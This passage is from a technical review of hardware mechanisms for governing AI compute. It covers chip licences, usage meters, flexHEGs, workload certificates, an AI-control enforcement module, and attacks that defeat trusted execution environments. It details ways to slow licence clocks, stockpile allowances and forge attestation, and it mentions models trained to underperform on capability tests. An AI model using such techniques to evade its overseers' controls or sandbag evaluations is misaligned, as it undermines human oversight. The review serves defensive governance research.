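The original software was closed, so Bettinger and colleagues built their own version from the published description and attacked it. To calibrate its counter, a TEE in their version asks the time server to send some replies immediately and others after one second, and compares how many ticks it counts during each wait. When the attacker delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds, the TEE counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. At that rate, a 30-day licence would last 33 days. Delaying the immediate replies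 instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

The fast clock also affected honest machines, because a Triad machine adopts any later time it receives from another machine. This doesn't help an owner who wants a longer licence, but a saboteur could use it to make other companies' licences expire early.

TriHaRd, the same team's next design, calibrates over a much longer period, about 100 seconds. Each machine compares its clock with the others' at least every 1.5 seconds but never adopts their time. In tests without an attack, clocks on separate machines stayed within one millisecond of the reference. In a test on a single server, Bettinger and colleagues slowed one of three clocks as far as they could without triggering an alarm. That clock's error stayed within 0.13 milliseconds, but its time service was available only 60% of the time.

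This is far more accurate than a monthly licence requires. Without an attack, Triad's clocks drifted by about 0.11 milliseconds a second, which would add up to only about five minutes in 30 days. More importantly, TriHaRd needs a majority of the machines to have honest operators. A company that owns the entire group does not meet this condition, so a regulator would have to run some of the machines or find independent parties to do so.

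### Limiting work instead of time

A regulator can avoid much of the problem by limiting how much work a chip does. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days it can do no more than:

30 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 2,592,000 seconds

2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

A licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations therefore lets a chip run at full speed for a month. The chip will halt after that many operations even if the owner stops the clock, sets it back or removes it.

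The meter could count something other than operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists running time, energy and data moved to memory among the possibilities. In his 2024 design, Petrie prefers clock cycles, the steps that pace a processor's work, because every AI chip can count them. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

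Cycles are only a rough measure of work. A chip can often do twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a limit on cycles allows more work when the owner uses the smaller format. A limit on operations has to specify the format or give each format a weight.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already counts operations, instructions, data traffic and power use, and designers could add logic that enforces a licensed maximum. The survey also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. Existing counters were designed to help engineers improve performance, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differ.

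The owner must also be unable to restore a spent allowance. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. Cutting the power erases any unused allowance, so the chip needs neither a clock nor a permanent record of past use.

Replacing a date with a quantity of work has a cost, because the owner can save unused allowance. Suppose a company leaves 10,000 of these chips idle for six months but keeps requesting monthly licences. It would then have:

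10,000 × 6 × 2.6 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 160 times the draft treaty's 10²⁴ threshold. If the regulator then stopped issuing licences because of an emergency, the company could still use all of it. Petrie suggests that regulators require attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Capping the allowance a chip can hold would also help.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a signed licence with both a budget and a time window, and the device halts when it reaches either limit. A working clock prevents the owner from saving unused budget for use after the window closes, and if the owner stops the clock, the budget still limits the work.

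A meter does not help with other tasks that need the date, such as checking whether a list of revoked keys is current. The regulator could attach the latest list to every licence, so that a chip must accept it to get more allowance. The meter would then limit how much work the chip can do with an old list, but not how long the chip can keep that list.

### When the chip does not know the time

Even a chip with a good clock may sometimes have no reliable date, for example when it restarts after a power cut while the network is down. If the chip then stops working, the time-based rule still holds, but an honest user loses work. Letting the chip continue avoids that loss, but a dishonest user can then get round the rule by unplugging the network cable and restarting.

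Stopping could be very disruptive. One network fault could halt thousands of chips during a training run, and an attacker could halt many companies' chips at once by disabling the regulator's servers. Some honest users are offline on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that many AI developers are trying to isolate their systems from outside networks to protect them from theft. These users could carry requests and licences in and out by hand, but they would have to do so more often if licences were shorter.

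A common compromise is a grace period, during which the chip keeps working without a confirmed date. The regulator has to assume that a dishonest owner will use all of it. For 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a seven-day grace period allows:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is six times the draft treaty's threshold. To stay below the threshold, the grace period would have to be shorter than 28 hours, which might not cover a serious network failure over a weekend. For a company with 100 such chips, a seven-day grace period would allow only 6 × 10²² operations, so a regulator could reasonably give small users a longer one.

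The chip could also run more slowly during the grace period. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions severe slowdown as an alternative to shutdown when a licence runs out. At a tenth of normal speed, the 10,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²³ operations in seven days, which is below the threshold. An honest company could keep essential services running, but a large training run would nearly stop.

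A grace period also needs protection against restarts. If the chip starts a new one every time it powers on, an owner can restart it every week and never need another licence. The chip should record how much of the grace period it has used in a monotonic counter, and restore the full period only when a new licence arrives. It should also measure the period in operations or cycles, because an owner who can stop the clock could otherwise extend a seven-day period indefinitely.

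## Governance designs built on these guarantees, 2024 to 2026

The licensed chip in the earlier examples is a simplified version of an idea that two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published in January 2024. Later designs were intended to make it deployable sooner, make its rules more flexible or adapt it to treaties between rival states.

### The CNAS and RAND reports

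The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and asked for technical ways to support the controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that export controls are a poor solution on their own, because they have to be far-reaching to work, which hurts American chip firms and may push buyers towards supply chains with no American suppliers. CNAS proposed using security features on the chips themselves.

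Under the CNAS proposal, a government or an international regulator would issue licences and renew them periodically, and could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew them. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quotes Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, on a more ambitious rule under which developers could deploy only models that had scored above a threshold on an evaluation, such as a safety evaluation.

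These rules need very different TCBs. A renewable licence depends on the chip's firmware, the memory that stores the licence, and a clock or meter. The evaluation rule also depends on the test software and the code that ties a score to one exact model. It needs remote attestation if outsiders are to believe the score.

RAND's report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described a scheme called offline licensing. Intel already sells processors with features that a licence unlocks, so the commercial idea is familiar. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a GPU in the RAND scheme drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ten thousand expired chips would therefore still do the work of 100 licensed ones, and Gloria Z calculated that this could reach the draft treaty's threshold in about four months.

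RAND also described a "Fixed Set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. This is meant to stop an owner from combining small groups of chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The TCB includes the chip's networking hardware and the list of approved chips, so the design needs secure boot and rollback protection but no clock. CNAS discussed a proposal to limit communication with chips outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second.

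Newer training methods make that limit less effective. A model with ten billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so two groups could exchange a full copy in 20 seconds. The INTELLECT-1 training run synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, so the exchange would take less than 1% of that interval.

RAND conceded that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" and called for more research on keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands. CNAS expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years for development, and widespread deployment to take another four years. IAPS, which worked with CNAS on the report, summarizes its recommendations in *Secure, Governable Chips*. They include a government group led by NIST and advance market commitments (promises to buy products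 that meet a set standard) to reward chip firms for better security.

### Offline licensing in full

In 2024, Petrie designed a minimal version of offline licensing to be installed on existing chips through a firmware update. Its only rule is that a chip without a licence must not compute. Petrie thought this would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the chip does not have to recognise different types of work.

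A licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, a licence number and the regulator's signature. It has no expiry date, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. The check works like this:

1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. It confirms that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used, and that the allowance is reasonable.
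3. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. If any check fails, the chip asks for another licence and refuses all work.
5. If every check passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, then adds the allowance to its meter.
6. The meter falls with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip's identity stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number stops reuse, but an owner who mistakenly loads licence 9 before licences 7 and 8 can no longer use those two. The allowance check rules out negative numbers, which badly written software can misread as very large positive ones.

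Petrie rated the hardware features that the design needs:

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Blocks altered firmware and older releases without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that is hard to modify | Records used licences and the chip's identity | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Attestation of the minimum firmware version and of licence use | Shows the regulator that the chip cannot return to old firmware and that the owner is using licences, not saving them | Medium |
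| Several usage meters | Makes tampering with the readings harder | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals an attack at inspection, or destroys the chip | Medium |

Petrie infers that the H100 has both of the high-importance features, since rollback protection itself requires secure memory.

The "medium" rating for attestation seems right if the main aim is to make smuggled chips useless, because a smuggler soon runs out of licences. It seems too low if the regulator wants to stop training in an emergency, because owners could stockpile licences. With attested records of use, the regulator could keep each chip's stock of licences to one or two weeks' worth.

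The trusted computing base includes the manufacturer's and regulator's signing keys, the start-up code, the firmware, the secure memory, the meter and the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie concedes that an owner might find a way to run work without triggering the meter check or to disable the halting mechanism, and that the defences depend on details of the chip. Physical attacks are also possible. Petrie responds that frontier training needs thousands of chips, so an attack that requires delicate work on each one may be too expensive or unreliable.

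Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and 12 for deployment in the best case. These were rough guesses by someone outside the chip companies. For chips already sold, a government could require the update by law, or make it a condition for buying more chips. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to a regulator, because a manufacturer might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity.

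### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to enforce many rules, including ones that nobody has written yet, whereas offline licensing enforces one simple rule. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report that followed in August, presented the idea as a tool for international governance.

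The fullest account is a three-part series from April 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt and sign it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records, so that a developer could prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that omits a required safety feature.

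The TCB consists of the guarantee processor and its firmware, the enclosure, the factories that make them, and the keys of whoever approves updates. The AI chip itself may not have to be included if, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the component that connects it to the network is replaced with a version that checks the chip's traffic. A verifier would then not need to trust the chip's internal workings, including the closed firmware that made the H100 hard to assess. The guarantee processor would ideally be open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

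FlexHEGs need all four guarantees. The processor must start only approved firmware, sign its claims and reject old rules. It also needs accurate time, because Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking the AI chip if its owner goes about three months without installing an update.

Control over updates could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states that must agree, or to some arrangement in between. An update may change who must approve the next one, so a single bad decision could transfer control permanently.

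How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a state is promising. If the state only wants to show what its chips have done, it is enough for the enclosure to leave evidence of tampering, which the other side would notice. A promise about the future is harder to secure, because a state that openly leaves a treaty does not care whether its tampering is noticed. Before anyone can remove the rule, the enclosure must disable the chip by erasing the keys and, if required, blowing many tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

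Petrie and Aarne are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They also call it an open problem to stop developers from training models to score low on capability tests deliberately. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that date looks unrealistic because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the design as needing research and development in April 2026.

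### Workload certificates for treaties

Treaty partners would want to know what each other's chips have computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe certificates that AI chips sign to record how they produced a result. A certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and training data, or that a particular model wrote a text. The process would work roughly as follows:

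1. The company loads a job and declares whether it is training a model or using one, and where in memory the model and data are.
2. System software on the chips compares this declaration with the code and the movement of data.
3. The software checks any required property, such as the result of a safety test, or records the data for a later check.
4. The chips sign a certificate.

The second step is an unsolved problem, because a company could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary data.

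A company could hand over valid certificates but withhold others. One remedy is for the chips to keep a count of certificates in secure storage. If an inspector receives 40 certificates, sends the chips a nonce, and gets back a signed count of 42, two certificates are missing.

The scheme requires secure boot that nobody can switch off. Otherwise, the owner could restart the chips with their own firmware, train a forbidden model for a week, then restart with the approved software. The approved software would have made no certificate during that week, so the count would still be 40 and match the certificates handed over. The count can reveal that a certificate was hidden, but not that work was done while the software that writes certificates wasn't running.

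Many chips let their owners disable secure boot. Baker and colleagues think a firmware update could probably remove the option, although earlier attempts by hardware companies had flaws that attackers could exploit. A hardware counter could instead count every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector could also ask for attestation at random moments and allow very little time for an answer, but this may not work for chips isolated from outside networks.

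Inspectors could also check the total by accounting for all the available computing time. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its certificates cover 650,000, the company has to explain the remaining 70,000, which is equal to about 97 chips running all month. This method works only if inspectors know how many chips exist and the company cannot secretly run them faster than declared.

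The TCB is large. It includes the security features of the AI chips and the servers' main processors, and the software that interprets each job. An owner could also connect compliant chips to chips without the software, so the compliant chips would have to check the identity of every chip they connect to.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. That count partly depends on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. Hardware flaws that cannot be repaired, like those in the boot ROMs described earlier, are a more serious worry.

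The working paper also proposes an option for states that fear a foreign off-switch. Some of a country's own chips could approve its licences while the other side monitors all communication with those chips, so the other side would learn about every licence but could not refuse any.

### Governable AI and its proof

*Governable AI*, the August 2025 design by Wang and colleagues, puts the rule-enforcement module described earlier between an AI system and the equipment it controls, which is a car in the main example. The AI runs on one device, and a separate controller with a TPM runs the module and connects to the steering and brakes. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe one or returns it to the AI for another attempt. Officials sign the rules on computers that stay offline, and the design can require several signatures.

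Wang and colleagues claim provable safety even against an AI of unlimited intelligence. To see what the proof establishes, write c for the AI's command, s for the state of the car, r for the rules and f(c, r, s) for the command that the module passes on. The premises are:

1. Some set of rules, r*, makes f(c, r*, s) acceptable for every command and every state.
2. The module's code computes f correctly.
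3. The controller runs only a module whose hash matches the signed one.
4. The module loads only rules whose hash matches the signed ones.
5. Nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same hash.

Premises 3 and 5 imply that the approved module is running. Premises 4 and 5 imply that it is using r*. Premise 2 then implies that its output is f(c, r*, s), and premise 1 implies that this output is acceptable.

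The logic is sound, but it depends mostly on its first two premises, that people have written adequate rules and that the module has no bugs. Wang and colleagues make the second premise more plausible by keeping the module simple and deterministic enough that engineers could test it exhaustively or verify it mathematically, but neither method can confirm that the rules are adequate.

The formal proof also doesn't cover commands that bypass the module. Wang and colleagues address these in a separate, informal argument that relies on the controller's operating system to let only the module control the steering and brakes. Their prototype uses Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The TPM can help show that nobody altered Linux before it started, but even an unaltered copy may contain flaws, and under the threat model the AI knows all of them. A much smaller operating system would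 support the claim better.

The formal model also does not rule out a return to old rules, because it has no version numbers and a superseded rule file keeps its valid signature. The module does compare version numbers during updates, but this prevents rollback only if an attacker cannot reset the stored number.

The proof excludes physical attacks. Wang and colleagues list nine ways to defeat the design, and seven of their defences depend directly or indirectly on this exclusion. An attacker who can open the hardware might extract the signing keys or compromise the trusted platform, which would undermine the protection of the module, the operating system and the rules. Wang and colleagues also mention, but set aside, the simpler attack of soldering the AI's output directly to the machinery.

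In the paper's experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to plan routes on 30 random maps, ten in each of three sizes, and tested each map ten times.

| Map size | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module rejected each illegal move and prompted the model to try again, so some of the improvement probably comes from extra attempts and feedback. In other tests, the controller rejected an altered module and altered rules, and blocked another program from opening the control port. These tests show that the ordinary mechanisms work, but they do not test the claim about an attacker with unlimited intelligence.

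### What the 2026 taxonomies found

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published two surveys in 2026 that rated governance mechanisms by readiness. The April survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, covered 20 mechanisms. Those it rated deployable were mostly administrative or external, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls. Trustworthy metering on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches all needed more research. Treaties would depend most on these less mature mechanisms.

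Location checks were closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Adding delay only makes the chip seem more distant. The survey cites an estimate of less than $1 million for several dozen servers over several years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chip owners could use such evidence to show that they have not diverted chips to banned buyers. Anyone who extracts the chip's attestation key can defeat the check by answering from somewhere else.

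The April survey also argues that the strength of protection needed depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware. Better-funded non-state groups could physically attack individual chips. A state could take a chip apart in a specialist laboratory, but repeating that on thousands of chips would be impractical, so a hidden change at the factory is the greater danger. The survey therefore recommends hardware that, like nuclear inspections, makes cheating expensive and leaves evidence of it.

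The September survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers the use of trained models. It found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for this stage already had a commercial technical basis, but none was adequate against a state-level operator with strong technical abilities. In this survey, "deployable" means that the underlying technology is in commercial use, possibly by customers who have no wish to defeat it. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

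### Existing chips, a separate device or a new chip

The designs offer three ways to put a rule into hardware:

| | Existing chips | Separate device | Redesigned chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 to 12 months, on Petrie's estimate | Shorter than a redesign, but without a firm estimate | 3.7 to 7.9 years, on Petrie and Aarne's estimate |
| Main cost | Writing and testing firmware | A device and enclosure for each chip or server | Design work, then replacing older chips |
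| Main weakness against the owner | Hardware built for other threats | The owner may disconnect or deceive the device | A flaw may affect every chip and be impossible to repair |

The best argument for using existing chips is their number. Baker and colleagues use an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing four million would cost $120 billion, whereas a firmware update needs no new hardware. The update would also give regulators early experience of issuing licences. A chip's owner might be able to break the protection, but a company that risks losing other business may not try. The manufacturer would have to cooperate and sign the update.

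A separate device suits rivals who do not trust each other's chips. Both sides can inspect its design, scan samples and supervise production, and engineers can build it for security without slowing the AI chip. It can also be added to existing machines, which avoids waiting for new ones. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. For a $30,000 GPU, 5% is $1,500, but the device's actual price is unknown.

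Choosing where to attach the device is difficult. Connections inside a server can carry terabytes a second and are hard to tap. Connections between servers are easier to tap, at around 100 gigabytes a second, but reveal less about each chip. Even at that speed, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so the device would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it passes. The owner may also try to route work around the device, which is why flexHEGs put it in the same enclosure as the AI chip.

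Designs that change the chip itself are the hardest for its owner to defeat. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls an essential circuit and checks licences independently. Defeating one block gains the owner almost nothing, whereas a firmware design may have a single point of failure. The blocks do not run updatable firmware, so their licence checks do not depend on secure boot or firmware rollback protection. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

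*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that this budget is probably too tight once each block has defences against electrical attacks. Each block also stores the regulator's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a leaked private key could compromise every chip unless licences need several signatures. Buyers would also want evidence that the factory built the published design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and production, and recommended combining several.

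The main objection is the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

A government can use more than one approach. Petrie designed the 2024 licences so that later hardware could use the same format and approval process. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting existing usage counters for domestic rules, where companies are likely to cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. A regulator could start licensing existing chips while engineers develop the other two approaches, as long as it does not treat the first version as secure enough for a treaty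 between rivals.

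## Attacks by the machine's owner, and the defences, 2024 to 2026

Designs for existing chips often rely on commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers broke the main Intel and AMD products with equipment costing about $10 to $1,000, and in some cases with software alone.

### What the makers leave out

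Google's security review describes the main purpose of Intel's TDX as protecting a virtual machine from a malicious or compromised host. The threats it lists are all software: the hypervisor, the operating system, the start-up firmware and other virtual machines. Intel says its server memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel says it published this limit in 2021.

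Excluding physical attacks may suit a cloud customer, whose provider guards the hardware and has a reputation to protect. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that this technology is supposed to guard against exactly this kind of attack. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, write that even in a well-run data centre an attacker might get physical access as an employee or contractor, by tampering with parts during delivery, or through a government order.

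Under a governance rule, the attacker has this access. Some blockchain services already work under similar conditions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that many of these services let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report. The operator owns the machine and can profit from cheating, while the other members see only the report. Chuang and colleagues broke several of these services, so the exclusion has failed in a setting close to a regulator's.

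### Encrypted memory without freshness

A server processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and a TEE encrypts the data before sending it there. Intel's original SGX, on PCs, could also detect altered or replayed data, but it protected at most 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped these checks to protect up to 1 TB on servers. The server version also uses deterministic encryption, so the same value written to the same address always encrypts to the same result.

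This leaks information even if nobody can break the encryption. Suppose a program keeps a licence's status, "valid" or "expired", at a fixed address. Someone watching the connection sees the encrypted values X, X, X, Y and learns that the status changed after the third. If they know from other evidence that the licence was valid at the start, they can recognise "valid" whenever X appears again. Such patterns can also expose parts of a secret key.

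The lack of freshness checks is a separate weakness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write to memory, the processor reads the old value and cannot tell that it is out of date. For example, a usage meter might reduce its allowance from 500 hours to 499, but if that write is blocked, the processor will read 500 again. This rollback needs no restart, so a monotonic counter that the program checks only at start-up does not detect it.

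A hash tree would detect an attacker restoring old data to memory. It resembles the tree in a transparency log, but the processor keeps the top hash inside the chip and changes it with every write. If memory consists of 64-byte blocks and each hash takes 8 bytes, one block holds eight hashes. The processor hashes every data block with a secret key, then hashes the blocks of hashes in the same way until one hash remains. If an attacker restores an old data block, it no longer matches the hash above it. If the attacker restores that hash too, the mismatch appears one level higher. The attacker cannot restore the top hash because it is inside the chip.

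The extra storage is:

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ... = 1/7, or about 14%

For 1 TB of data, that is roughly 150 GB of hashes. The number of levels also grows with the memory:

512 MB: 2²³ blocks, 8 levels

1 TB: 2³⁴ blocks, 12 levels

In the simplest version, every write to 1 TB of memory would update hashes at all 12 levels. Processors can avoid much of this work by keeping recently used hashes on the chip, but that helps less when a program uses a lot of memory. The processor makers put speed first because cloud customers pay for it.

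### Seven attacks

Four of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. BadRAM, from December 2024, used memory modules that misreported their size, and the makers responded with firmware that checks the memory at start-up. Battering RAM got past this check because its interposer turns malicious only later, "with just a flip of a switch", according to its inventors (The Hacker News, 2025). De Meulemeester (2026) reports that the attack could forge attestation on fully updated AMD systems and extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on.

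Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes Battering RAM together with WireTap, a more expensive device that only reads the encrypted traffic. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's type of attack to DDR5, which current servers use, and DDRop went further by discarding data on its way to DDR5 memory.

The other two attacks need no equipment. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) uses altered start-up firmware to mislead AMD's security processor. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) interferes with a protected virtual machine from another thread on the same processor core.

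| Attack | Assumption that failed | Access needed | Equipment | Forged attestation? | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Memory modules report their size correctly | Brief physical access to a module | About $10 | Yes, on AMD | Firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Memory that passes the start-up check keeps behaving | Physical access and control of the server's software | $50 | Yes, on Intel and AMD | Out of scope |
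| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Encrypted traffic reveals nothing useful | As above | About $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Encrypted traffic reveals nothing useful, even on DDR5 | As above | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Two threads on one core cannot disturb each other | Administrator control of the server | None | Not among the attacks shown | Processor updates |
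| Fabricked (April 2026) | The security processor's data reaches memory | Control of start-up firmware and hypervisor | None | Yes, on AMD | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Memory holds the latest value | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of watching a server's memory connection at about $170,000. The lower price matters for Petrie's argument that an attack on thousands of chips may be too expensive. For 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, one DDRop device per server would cost:

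1,250 × $159 ≈ $199,000

At $30,000 each, the GPUs would cost $300 million, so the devices would add less than 0.1% to the cost. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installation takes minutes. Even at half an hour per server, the work would take 625 hours, or about a month for four people. Their price for the device excludes assembly labour and the cost of developing the attack, but they have published the design.

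These attacks target the main processor's TEE, so they would not directly defeat a licence check inside a GPU. The H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, with no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. This is a good reason to put a licence check on the GPU. Designs that run a safety filter or a log in a protected virtual machine lack this physical protection.

### Flaws that updates fix, and flaws that makers decline to fix

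AMD released patches against both of the 2026 software attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, Schlüter and colleagues confirmed Fabricked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD also listed firmware updates for the two previous generations. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025, before the public disclosure.

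Once a vendor has patched a component of the trusted computing base, a verifier can require machines to have the patch. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how attestation can show whether a machine has such a patch for Intel's own products. The EPYC Milan attack shows that this check can be defeated, because an owner who has a chip's root secret can claim any version.

AMD rated StackWarp medium severity. The attacker needs administrator rights, which every owner of a licensed server has. The discoverers also advise operators to switch off hyperthreading for sensitive work, so that two threads can't share a core. AMD's attestation reports show whether hyperthreading is on, so a regulator could make switching it off a licence condition.

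Patching one attack may not prevent related ones. Fabricked corrupted the routing of data inside AMD's processors. In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that corrupts the routing in a different way, and can also read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

Intel and AMD take a different position on interposers. Intel did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, and says no simple software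 patch is possible.

The reason is technical as well as commercial. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, because it is built into the circuit. The makers never claimed to stop these attacks, so they have not broken a promise. But without a patch, regulators have no repaired version to require. A fully updated machine can still be vulnerable, and a company that checks its equipment only against the CVE catalogue may never notice.

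### False reports that look valid

Anyone who copies an attestation key can sign with it on any machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key from a server with the official status "UpToDate". They could then use it to approve their own attestation keys and sign reports for software running with no protection. The reports had genuine certificates and valid signatures. A nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign each new one as it arrives.

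A forged report from the main processor also undermines attestation of the GPU. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, explain that NVIDIA's protected mode relies on the virtual machine as its trust anchor. The main processor's report identifies the software that is running. If that software is approved, the verifier relies on it to check which GPU is attached, which links the GPU's report to the main processor's. If the main processor's report is false, the approved software may never have run. Chuang and colleagues passed verification by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, while running an AI chat program outside any TEE. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU.

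An attack on one machine does more damage when machines share secrets. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, gave all its validators the same master key and relied on SGX to hide it. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking one node. A regulator should avoid this arrangement, for instance by never giving all licensed chips a common key that can approve licences.

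DDRop and Fabricked forge attestation reports without stealing a key. The genuine hardware signs a false measurement, so a virtual machine with a backdoor passes verification as the approved one.

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft, and a register of permitted chips limits the damage before then. But revocation doesn't detect theft. If a key leaked on an unknown day in March and the manufacturer heard about it in September, the regulator could no longer rely on about six months of reports. Revocation also doesn't repair the machine, so the next key is as easy to extract as the last. The regulator could reject the whole generation of processors, but that would also reject honest owners' machines. Intel says the TEE.fail research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, so moving to a newer Intel server would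 not have solved the problem in October 2025.

### Enclosures and inspected sites

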